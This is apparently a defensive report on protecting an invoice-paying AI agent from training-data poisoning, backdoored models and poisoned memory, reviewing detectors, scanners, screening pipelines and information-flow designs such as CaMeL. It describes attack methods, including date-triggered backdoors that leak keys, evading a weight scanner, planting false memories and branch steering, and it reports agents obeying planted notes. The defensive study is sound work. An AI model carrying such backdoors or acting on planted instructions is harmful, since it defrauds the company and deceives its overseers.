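Poisoned examples are harder to detect when they resemble the surrounding data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a set of mathematics problems. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because they read like ordinary exercises. The company's fine-tuning set is about the same size, and a poisoned invoice would probably look just as ordinary.

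The attack in *Phantom Transfer* is even harder to filter. In one example, the researchers told a model to love the United Kingdom and to answer general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Another model fine-tuned on the remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion, still learned to name the UK as its favourite. A judge given a full description of the attack flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and rewriting every answer weakened the effect but did not reliably stop it. Nobody has shown that this method can redirect a payment, but a hidden preference for one supplier would be a serious fault in an agent that also chose where to buy.

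Even a good filter can also miss too much poison. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and the developer removes 99% of them, 250 remain. But a strict filter discards useful data. The best recent results come from narrower problems. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images paired with text, found an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 datasets while wrongly removing 5.4% of the clean examples. Three other filters found between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poison. If the company's invoices were scanned images and 50 of the 5,000 were poisoned, a filter with TraceGuard's error rates would find 49 of them and discard about 267 good invoices, a reasonable loss for fine-tuning data.

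Some methods compare new data with a small set of examples that people have verified. The verification has to be very thorough. *SAGE* reports that the performance of five representative methods collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned, and that one detector did worse than chance with a single bad image among 100. *SAGE* proposes using verified poisoned examples as well as clean ones, which gives the company a reason to keep every forged invoice its staff catch.

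### Spectral signatures

Filters that read the text can miss poisoned examples that a model processes differently from clean ones. In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed looking for traces of poisoning inside the model. A model converts each example into a *representation*, a long list of numbers that encodes what it has detected in the example. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger, examples containing that trigger may have unusual representations, which leave a trace called a "spectral signature".

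The method was designed for classifiers, models that sort items into categories, and it handles one category at a time. For the invoices labelled "pay", it would work as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison, and record the representation $r_i$ of each of the $n$ examples.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$, from each one.
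3. Stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector, $v$. This is the direction in which the examples vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction:

$$s_i = \big((r_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train the model again. The original method removes one and a half times as many as the largest amount of poison the defender expects.

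Suppose 5 of 100 examples are poisoned. Along one direction, the clean examples all have the value 0 and the poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores $(0 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$ and each poisoned one scores $(10 - 0.5)^2 = 90.25$. Sorting the examples from highest to lowest score puts the five poisoned ones first.

If half the examples are poisoned, the average is 5 and every example scores 25, so the scores can't be used to tell which are bad.

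The method also fails when there is very little poison. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, the variance along this direction is $100\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 4.75 with 5% poison but about 0.025 with 250 poisoned examples in a million. Ordinary invoices also differ in harmless ways, such as length or language. If the variance due to length is 1, length becomes the top direction in the second case, and the method removes the longest invoices and keeps the poison. An attacker can get a similar result by designing examples whose representations stay close to those of clean ones.

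In 2021, SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures, used robust statistics, which are less sensitive to extreme values, to estimate how clean data normally varies, so that harmless variation would hide less of the poison. Draganov and colleagues tested both methods against Phantom Transfer, using representations from a separate text model. After filtering with spectral signatures, the attack succeeded about as often as it did after removing 10% of the examples at random. The test was harsher than the method was built for, because every example was poisoned, leaving no clean majority to compare against.

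More recent work breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features instead of looking for a single direction. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which a company checking an unknown dataset can't do.

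### Voting among models trained on separate data

All of these filters can miss some poison, and nobody can say in advance how much. A *certified* defence mathematically guarantees that a limited amount of poison cannot change the result. In an influential version published by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi in 2020, the developer splits the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote.

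Suppose the company has 50 such models, and 35 vote to hold a suspicious invoice while 15 vote to pay it. Poison in one part of the data can affect only the model trained on that part. At worst it moves one vote from "hold" to "pay", which reduces the lead by two. The number of poisoned parts that the decision can withstand is therefore

$$\frac{35 - 15}{2} = 10$$

Ten changed votes produce a tie at 25 each. If the company holds the invoice after a tie, the decision stays the same with ten poisoned parts but might change with eleven. This guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poisoned examples. It requires the developer to assign each example to a part based on its own content, for instance by its hash, so that adding one example doesn't move others into different parts.

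The guarantee is weak against an attacker who can plant many examples. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 50 parts, each part gets about five and hardly any part stays clean, so the vote is no longer certified. The vote might still be correct, because each model would have been trained on far fewer poisoned documents than the 100 that were too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

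The larger problem is that the developer would have to replace one strong model with 50 weak ones and run all 50 for every decision. The 13-billion-parameter models in that study learned from 260 billion tokens. A fiftieth of that is 5.2 billion tokens, which at the same ratio is enough for a model of only 260 million parameters. Voting also needs answers that can be counted. Fifty models can vote on "pay" or "hold", but if each writes an email to the supplier, the emails will probably all differ.

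The company could apply the idea to fine-tuning alone by making 50 copies of a model and training each on 100 invoices. This is practical if fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model. All 50 copies would still share any backdoor in the original, so the guarantee would cover only the invoices.

The National Security Agency and its partners recommended a looser version in 2025, in which several distinct models reach a consensus. This is much more practical for language models because a company can use existing ones. But it has no certificate, and models from different developers may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. The agencies also apply consensus to the data itself. A developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them.

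### Scanning a finished model

Most companies download or rent a model and never see its training data, so they can only examine the model itself. Ordinary tests of ability don't reveal poisoning. In Hu's experiments with models of 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%, and the poisoned agents almost never issued the command when the trigger was absent.

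Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. The scanner prompts the model with special tokens from its chat format, and a poisoned model often responds with fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor. According to the accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), these fragments can include the trigger, the prompt and the intended output.

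The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and tests how they affect the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier. The scanner then produces a ranked list of likely triggers.

Other scanners need different kinds of access. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a statistic from the weights without running the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only the model's answers. It feeds each answer back in as the next prompt, or repeats the same prompt, to see whether the planted behaviour appears. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of each answer, as the model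 gives it, with that of normal answers. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three models with backdoors and five clean ones.

| Scanner | Published result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Effective, with a "low" false positive rate, on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters; the announcement gives no figures | Works best when the trigger always produces the same output |
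| Statistic from the weights | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Found 0 of 16 when the attacker had adapted to it |
| Output-to-input loops | The two methods found a trigger in 2.16% and 0.83% of tries; false alarms in 2 of 1,185 clean tries for one and 0 of 1,200 for the other | Found nothing in 200 tries on one poisoned model |
| Semantic drift | 92.5% accuracy with no false positives | Tested on one backdoored model |
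| Weight-space scanner | Labelled clean models "suspicious" | Harmless text, such as a tutorial on encoding, set off false alarms during development |

These figures are not comparable because some count models and others count tries. A rate per try can look misleadingly safe. Two false alarms in 1,185 tries is 0.17%, but if that rate applied evenly, a clean model tested 200 times would have about a 29% chance of raising at least one. In the test, both false alarms came from the same clean model.

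For a buyer, the weight-based scanner's 14 successes and 16 failures are probably the most important result. The attacker defeated the scanner by freezing the parts of the model that it reads, training the backdoor into the rest, and then filling the frozen parts with other changes. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Once a scanner is public, a careful attacker can test a poisoned model against it before uploading the model. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against old or careless attacks but much weaker evidence against an attack aimed at the company.

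Scanners can also miss triggers based on meaning. For example, a fraudster might want the agent to misbehave whenever an invoice is large and comes from a foreign supplier. In that case, a scanner has no fixed string to rebuild. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only one step of the scanner.

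Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the meaning that triggers it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can describe its own trigger. To use this method, the company would need to be able to retrain the model.

Unlike a general scanner, the purchasing company knows what harm to look for. It can give the agent thousands of test invoices and count payments to unapproved accounts. The tests should use the company's real name, suppliers and file paths, because Hu's most effective trigger was a company name, which a test with invented names would have missed. They should also run with the computer's clock set to future dates. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SilentCall, in which an agent behaved correctly until a chosen year and then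 added a call that sent out passwords or keys on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Standard alignment benchmarks did not detect the attack, but monitoring the agent's tool calls, auditing the weights, and sampling more varied answers than the model normally gives each did.

### What a supplier's assurance is worth

A company that can't inspect the training data may ask the developer to vouch for it. The National Security Agency and its partners advise caution about any model without assurances, and suggest requiring formal certification that it is free from known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known compromised data, a developer that has never checked for poisoning can sign it honestly.

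The agencies accept that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and they describe the work as a best effort. They therefore ask developers to disclose how they filter and to provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. The purchasing company could ask the developer to plant harmless marked examples in a copy of its data and report how many the filters removed. That figure would be more informative than a general statement about quality, though it would apply only to poison similar to the planted examples.

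The contract should also require the developer to tell the company promptly if a training data source turns out to be compromised, and to state which versions of the model were trained on it. The company will get no such commitments with a free model from an anonymous publisher, so it should assume that the model may contain a backdoor and should not rely on the model alone to catch forged invoices before they are paid.

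## Screening what an agent retrieves and stores

Even an agent whose model hasn't been tampered with reads new emails and invoices every day and saves notes on some of them. Software can screen this material before the agent saves it, and again when the agent retrieves it for a later task. This screening catches many hidden commands, but it is much worse at catching notes that merely state something false, such as the wrong bank account for a supplier.

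### How a false note gets in and comes back

The purchasing agent can store a claim from a fraudster's email and later treat it as part of its own records. The claim can also spread to new notes. If the agent pays a forged invoice because of the claim and saves a note about the payment, two notes then support the wrong bank account. *MemoryDojo* found that planted content spread to new entries in all five memory systems it tested.

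*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) summarises three earlier attacks which showed that the data an agent retrieves and stores can be tampered with. PoisonedRAG succeeded about 90% of the time after adding five specially written texts per question to a document collection. AgentPoison planted examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base, which the agent would retrieve when a later request contained a trigger. MINJA needed no direct access to the memory, because the attacker used the agent like any other user and led it to store false reasoning.

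A fraudster outside the purchasing company can't chat with its agent but can send it things to read. Dash and colleagues tested this situation with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases in which files, web pages, emails and other material contain planted text. They ran six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and counted how often the agents saved the planted text to memory.

| Attack | What it could look like in the purchasing case | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes |
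|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An invoice tells the agent to remember a new account | 18% | 43% |
| Conditional command | An email tells the agent to save the account once the user says "yes" | 68% | 76% |
| Repetition | Several documents repeat the claim, so it survives when the agent summarises them | 45% | 85% |
| Plausible fact | A letter mentions in passing that the supplier has changed banks | 8% | 65% |
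| False precedent | A made-up record describes how someone resolved an earlier account mismatch by paying | 32% | 73% |
| Planted procedure | A task teaches the agent a reusable routine with a harmful step in it | Not applicable | 58% |

Both agents ran the same language model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes has looser rules on what to save and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. After storing a plausible fact, Hermes acted on it in 42% of follow-up sessions and OpenClaw in 6%. The chance that a planted fact was both stored and acted on was about 27% for Hermes (0.645 × 0.421) and 0.5% for OpenClaw (0.083 × 0.059). A company can apparently avoid much of the danger by choosing an agent that saves little and specifying exactly what it may save.

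Agents that save nearly everything do worse. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false emails and calendar invites to office assistants with five memory designs, each running on four models. One email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, so that the assistant would later send that colleague's mail to the attacker. This closely resembles a false change of bank account. Across 16 scenarios, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%.

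### How long a stored note keeps working

An attack that works on an empty memory may fail once the agent has been in use. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attacker tried to make the agent look up one patient's records under another patient's number. On GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts when the memory was empty, but in only 6.7% when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient.

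The agent retrieved only three entries per request, and these were usually genuine. When the researchers let it retrieve ten, the attack's success rate rose to 38%. They tested only one pair of patients. The agent chose entries by how closely their spelling matched the request, which favoured the genuine entries because the poisoned ones also contained the other patient's number.

*MemoryDojo* filled its memory systems with about 50 harmless conversations before planting an attacker's instruction. The instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one of the five systems. But runs contained up to 60 tasks, and in the system with the 5.3% rate, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of runs. The 45% figure matters more to a company that pays hundreds of invoices a month.

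Time alone does not seem to weaken instructions planted in an agent's stored files. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in agents' memory files and lists of scheduled tasks, then started five fresh sessions. They found no steady decline in how often the agents obeyed. The file stays the same between sessions, so there is little reason for its effect to fade.

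The researchers also told agents at the start of each session that they could inspect and edit their memory, but the agents did not delete or correct any entries. A general warning in the system prompt had more effect, mostly on what the agents saved. It cut the share of planted notes that GLM-5 stored from 25% to about 3%, and the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored from 22% to zero. Qwen3, the weakest of the three models, stored more planted notes with the warning than without it. It therefore seems best to stop a planted note before the agent saves it, but a written warning does not do this reliably.

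### A four-stage screening pipeline

Aegis, an open-source memory system built by Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs, screens every note before storing it. The note passes through four stages, and any of them can flag it:

1. *Format checks* look at the note's length, structure and character encoding.
2. *A secrets detector* searches for passwords, access keys, card numbers and personal data, so that the agent doesn't keep them.
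3. *Fixed rules* search for typical attack phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or send data elsewhere.
4. *A language-model classifier* reads the note and judges whether it is an attack. To save time and money, it runs only on some notes, such as those from untrusted sources, those that other agents will share, and those that the rules flagged but let through.

Karunanidhi added the stages one at a time and measured what the pipeline caught. The tests used direct and indirect prompt injections, along with harmless sentences full of words that often appear in attacks.

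| Stages in use | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless trigger-word sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Format checks and secrets | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Format checks, secrets and rules | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| All four | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The rules for spotting injections caught no indirect injections. The secrets detector caught 155 of 250, but only because those attacks happened to contain text that looked like a password or key. A forged invoice doesn't need to contain either, so the purchasing company would have to rely mainly on the classifier.

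Other detectors also work best on text that reads like a command. Dash and colleagues tested four defences designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to screen items and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of the attacks that used commands or repetition, but only 43% of the planted facts, precedents and procedures. Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model and found a larger gap. It detected 85% of emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

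Training on examples of memory poisoning did not solve the problem. In Dash's tests, a smaller detector called PIGuard improved from 38% to 48% overall after retraining, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks than the original.

### 360 false memories and no alarms

Karunanidhi then tested the four-stage pipeline on notes that contained no commands, using LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model was given the correct answer, made up a wrong one and wrote three short, ordinary-sounding exchanges that stated the wrong answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false memories put the number at 15. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored material.

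The pipeline rejected none of the false memories. The agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 (102 correct answers) to 0.300 (36 correct answers). A false memory ranked first in the search results for every question. The agent retrieved 15 memories at a time, and a fifth of them were false, so all three false memories reached it.

The agent had about 250 genuine memories for each question, far more than the six that had protected the hospital agent. The genuine memories didn't help here because the false ones reused the wording of the question and so ranked above them. The attacker had to know what someone would ask, which is easy in the purchasing case because the agent is sure to look for the supplier's bank account at some point.

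A better classifier would probably not have changed the result. Take two notes saying that a supplier's account number ends in 4417 and in 4471. One is true and the other is false, but nothing in the wording shows which. If true and false notes are worded alike, then a screen that sees only the text must flag both kinds equally often:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{false note}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{true note})$$

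A screen can distinguish false account numbers from correct ones only when the fraudster leaves a trace, such as an odd phrase or invalid check digits. A competent fraudster with a real bank account will leave neither, so a screen that stopped 80% of the false numbers would also stop 80% of the correct ones.

Asking a model to rate how trustworthy a note is doesn't solve this problem. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on a model's judgement. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored no memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries with a perfect score of 1, and 54 of them were poisoned.

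*ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses a model to check several times whether the source material supports a proposed note, and saves the note only if the average score is high enough. This can stop an agent from storing something it made up. But a note containing a false account number from a forged letter would probably pass, because the letter supports it.

Torres and colleagues designed a screen that did stop most of the planted facts with three of their four models. It is a seven-point checklist that covers, among other things, who sent the information and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Agents using it stored about 15% of the attack messages with those three models, but 77% with the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B. The checklist doesn't detect falsehood, and it would probably also reject many genuine notices of a new account. This is acceptable for bank details, since the agent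 should get them from the registry anyway. Karunanidhi also tried ranking notes by source, and other researchers propose permanently fixing a note's authority according to its origin. Both are ways to limit what untrusted information can do without judging whether it is true.

### Comparing a claim with an outside record

To verify an account number, the company has to compare it with a source other than the note, and the obvious one is the supplier registry. Before any payment, a program can look up the supplier in the registry and hold the payment if the account number there differs from the one in the payment order.

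Ordinary software, not the language model, should make this comparison. The attack in *SkillSafetyBench* uses a planted note to explain away account mismatches. It depends on the agent deciding whether a mismatch matters, so the note would not affect a program that only compares digits.

The record also has to be outside the attacker's control. In one test in *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent received an email with altered values and compared them with five other local sources. The five matched each other but not the email, so the agent flagged it as likely fraud. In a later version of the attack, all five sources matched the fraudulent value, and the agent accepted it. Checking several records is no safer than checking one if the same person can change them all. The registry is therefore a useful check only if the agent can't edit it and the accounts manager confirms every new account by phone.

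Banks in the euro area offer another check, described in Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name and account belong together. The answer is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible", and for a close match the payer sees the name linked to the account. The service is free and covers ordinary and instant transfers in euros. PwC Legal notes that payment firms outside the euro area have until 9 July 2027 to introduce it.

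The purchasing company should take the name for this check from its registry. If the agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, a fraudster can supply a pair that belong together. Software should hold the payment unless the answer is a match, because the agent might reason its way to accepting a close match. A match shows only that the named business holds the account, not that the company owes it money.

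Some false notes record a step as done when it was not, such as the accounts manager's call to a supplier, so that the agent skips it. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, address this by keeping a separate log of safety steps. Only the software that carries out a step can write to the log, and a chain of keyed hashes reveals any later change. When an agent tries to skip a step because its memory lists it as done, the software checks the log for a matching entry and, if there is none, makes the agent carry out the step.

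In one scenario, an agent had to confirm a purchase with the user before completing it. Across three such scenarios, forged notes in ordinary language made GPT-4o skip the required step in 295 of 300 trials. With the log check in place, the model never skipped the step, and the check never blocked an agent that had a genuine log entry for it.

This protects only the decisions that developers have connected to the log. The entries must also be specific. If the purchasing company's log records only that someone called the supplier, a genuine call in January could be taken as confirmation of a new account number in June. The entry should include the account number that the supplier confirmed.

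The company can check other claims in the same way, comparing an agreed discount with the signed contract, and a claim that goods have arrived with the warehouse's receipts. For many notes, such as one saying that a supplier is slow to answer emails in August, there is no record to check them against. The agent can keep these if they don't affect whom it pays or how much.

Checking notes one by one also misses attacks on the memory as a whole. *MemForm* (2026) includes tests that replace part of an agent's history with fabricated supporting records, or change which experiences it keeps. Suppose the purchasing agent still has its notes on three harmless account mismatches but has lost its note on a fourth that was fraud. The remaining notes are true, and no registry or contract contradicts them, but together they suggest that mismatches are safe to ignore. The comparison before each payment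 would still stop the next mismatched payment.

### False alarms and the case for screening

Suppose the company's agents save 10,000 notes in a month, and 10 of them are malicious. Karunanidhi describes the pipeline as catching 0.832 of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 1.5%. At those rates, the company would get

$$10 \times 0.832 \approx 8 \text{ true alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.015 \approx 150 \text{ false ones.}$$

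Only about one alarm in 19 would be real. However, the 1.5% false-alarm rate comes from a test on 339 harmless sentences that researchers had deliberately filled with trigger words, and most business writing is not like that. The rate also covers only the first three stages, which caught just 62% of the indirect injections. The full pipeline caught 83.2% but flagged 3.5% of the same harmless sentences, which would mean about 350 false alarms a month.

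On ordinary harmless text, the full pipeline flagged at most about 0.1%, or roughly 10 notes in 10,000. The purchasing company's rate would probably fall between these figures. Suppliers often write things like "please disregard our previous invoice", which closely resembles an order to ignore earlier instructions. The company can measure its own rate by running the screen on a month of old emails before relying on it.

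The estimate of eight true alarms also depends on all ten malicious notes containing commands like those in the test. If the notes are plainly worded false statements, the best estimate from Karunanidhi's experiment is that the screen will catch none of them. None of these figures accounts for an attacker who knows how the screen works and adapts to it.

Screening is still worth having, partly because it adds little overhead. The first three stages of Aegis take tens of microseconds per note. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a language-model screen in the absence of attacks. The screen blocked 9 of 2,250 harmless conversation turns and increased token use by 1.5%. Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

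A filter that checked memories at retrieval made more mistakes. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it checked and withheld at least one memory for 15% of questions. Bhowmik had 50 of the dropped memories reviewed, and only 2 had been dropped correctly. The filter received each memory as a short fragment, without the question or the conversation it came from, and checked it again every time the agent retrieved it. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter that context but did not test this.

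A retrieval filter can still be useful as a backup. When Torres and colleagues added one to their checklist, the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour averaged 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, even though that model had let most of the planted messages into memory. With the other three models, the average was below 12%. The two defences together had little effect on how well the assistants did their normal work.

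The strongest reason to keep a screen is that it makes the remaining attacks easier to handle. A fraudster can hide a command for anything the agent's tools allow, such as forwarding contracts or deleting emails, and the company can't prepare a separate check for each one. If the screen stops most commands, the fraudster has to rely more on false statements. Statements meant to redirect a payment have to concern accounts, amounts or approvals, and the company can check all three against its records.

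The company should keep flagged notes in a separate queue that the agent can't search, along with the email or document each came from, so that staff can restore genuine notes. It also needs a rule for when the classifier is unavailable. In Bhowmik's tests, the software retried a failed check and stopped the run if the retry also failed. The purchasing agent can usually work for a few hours without a new note, so it should wait until the classifier is running again before saving anything.

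## Limiting what information from untrusted sources can do

Screening software can attach an *origin label* to an account number, recording that it came from an email and not from the supplier registry. Neither the label nor the wording shows whether the number is correct, but the company can use the label to limit what an outsider's claim can achieve. Ranking moves memories from untrusted sources down the agent's search results, while gating lets the agent read them but keeps them from triggering payments and other actions with real consequences.

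### Ranking memories by origin

Karunanidhi tested ranking in Aegis, the memory system whose screen had let through all 360 false memories. Aegis scores every stored memory and gives the agent the 15 with the highest scores. Leaving out terms for age, past usefulness and other metadata, the score of a memory $m$ for a query $q$ is

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m)$$

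The similarity $\text{sim}(q, m)$ measures how closely the memory matches the query in meaning. The trust value $\tau(m)$ depends only on the channel the memory came through. It is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust each count.

Take a trusted memory $a$ and an untrusted memory $b$ that are equal in every other respect. The trusted one ranks higher if

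$$w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, a) + 0.7\, w_t > w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, b)$$

which is the same as

$$\text{sim}(q, b) - \text{sim}(q, a) < \frac{0.7\, w_t}{w_s}$$

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest lead in similarity that trust can cancel. The wording of the false memories gave them a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. Aegis's default weights gave a margin of only 0.175, so Karunanidhi also tried a higher trust weight.

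| | No ranking by trust | Shipped weights | Raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust weight $w_t$ | – | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Similarity weight $w_s$ | – | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Margin | – | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| Questions where a false memory ranked first | 100% | 87% | 2% |
| Share of retrieved memories that were false | 20% | 20% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |

The shipped weights produced two more correct answers out of 120 than no defence, a difference that could easily be chance. The raised weights recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the attack.

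The raised weights can also keep useful information from reaching the agent. An untrusted memory can now score at most 0.45, even if it matches the query perfectly. A trusted memory with a similarity of only 0.46 scores $0.46 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.35 \approx 0.452$ and beats it. To test this effect, Karunanidhi planted nothing false and labelled the genuine evidence for each question as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without ranking by trust to 0.042 with the raised weights, because none of the evidence reached the agent for any of the 120 questions. The agent rarely made anything up and said it didn't know in 96% of its answers.

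Ranking did better in another test, where most of the untrusted memories were harmless and irrelevant. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.317 to 0.700, but part of that gain came from removing irrelevant memories. Ranking suits the purchasing agent less well, because much of the information it needs to remember, such as a new delivery date or a supplier's holiday closure, arrives in emails from outside.

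Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the trust weight would work well, and proposes a quota that caps how many of the retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources. Nobody has tested the quota yet. It would let an agent retrieve some genuine outside information, but the cap would have to be very low. In the original attack, the false memories filled only 3 of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. Even a cap of one would admit one forged notice, which is enough for an attack to succeed if a purchasing agent believes it.

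### Information-flow control and Biba's rule

Gating accepts that the agent will sometimes believe a false note, and limits what the note can cause. It builds on *information-flow control*, a method from the 1970s in which software attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as programs copy and combine the data. Labels can record who may read something or how far to trust it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual scheme for agents, which has two trust labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted:

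$$T \sqcup U = U$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for combining two labels. If the purchasing agent writes a payment order using a supplier name from the registry and an account number from an email, the whole order is untrusted. A policy specifies which labels each tool accepts. For payments, it might require that the decision to pay and the account number both come only from trusted data. Ordinary software checks the policy before every tool call, so a fraudster can't get around it by wording an email more cleverly.

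Kenneth Biba set out the underlying integrity rule in 1977. In its strict form, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. An agent that can send payments could not read emails at all under this rule. Systems for agents usually relax the restriction on reading by letting the agent read the email and labeling the agent untrusted from then on. The restriction on writing applies directly to the purchasing agent, which should never be able to copy a number from an email into the supplier registry.

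Lowering the agent's label causes a problem called *label creep*. After the agent reads one email, everything it does in that session counts as untrusted, including a payment to a different supplier. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in teams of agents splitting tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Restrictive labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly. In one typical setting, routing every message through one coordinator put about 5 percentage points more of the tool calls under a restrictive label. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation involved no language models, so these figures describe only how labels spread. They still suggest that any such system needs a safe way to make some data trusted again. The purchasing company can also reduce the problem by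 starting a new session for each invoice.

### What CaMeL-style designs cover

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, avoids much of the label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It uses two language models. A clerk's request to pay this month's invoice from a certain supplier would go through these steps:

1. The *privileged* model reads the clerk's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program for the whole task.
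2. The program fetches the invoice and passes it to the *quarantined* model, which extracts the amount. This model cannot use any tools.
3. The program looks up the supplier's account number in the registry.
4. Before the payment, the software running the program checks where each value came from and whether the policy allows it.

An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return a wrong amount, but it can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the company's contracts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner may open a hidden value when it has to, but then becomes untrusted itself. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks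 while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read.

These designs leave a gap that matters to a company that pays invoices. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built an agent on an information-flow system whose security they proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The system could have blocked all payments based on untrusted files, but then the task would also have failed when the file was genuine. The same case succeeded against CaMeL in its developers' own evaluation, and they regard it as outside what the design should prevent.

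An invoice also specifies whom the company should pay. CaMeL protects the purchasing agent only if the program takes the account number from the registry, as in step 3, and checks the amount against the purchase order. If the program takes both from the invoice, and no policy forbids it, a forged invoice can cause a fraudulent payment without containing any hidden instruction.

Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. If the program pays invoices marked "urgent" immediately and queues the rest for review, a fraudster can avoid review by marking an invoice "urgent". The privileged model should therefore never write a program in which text from a supplier determines whether a check takes place.

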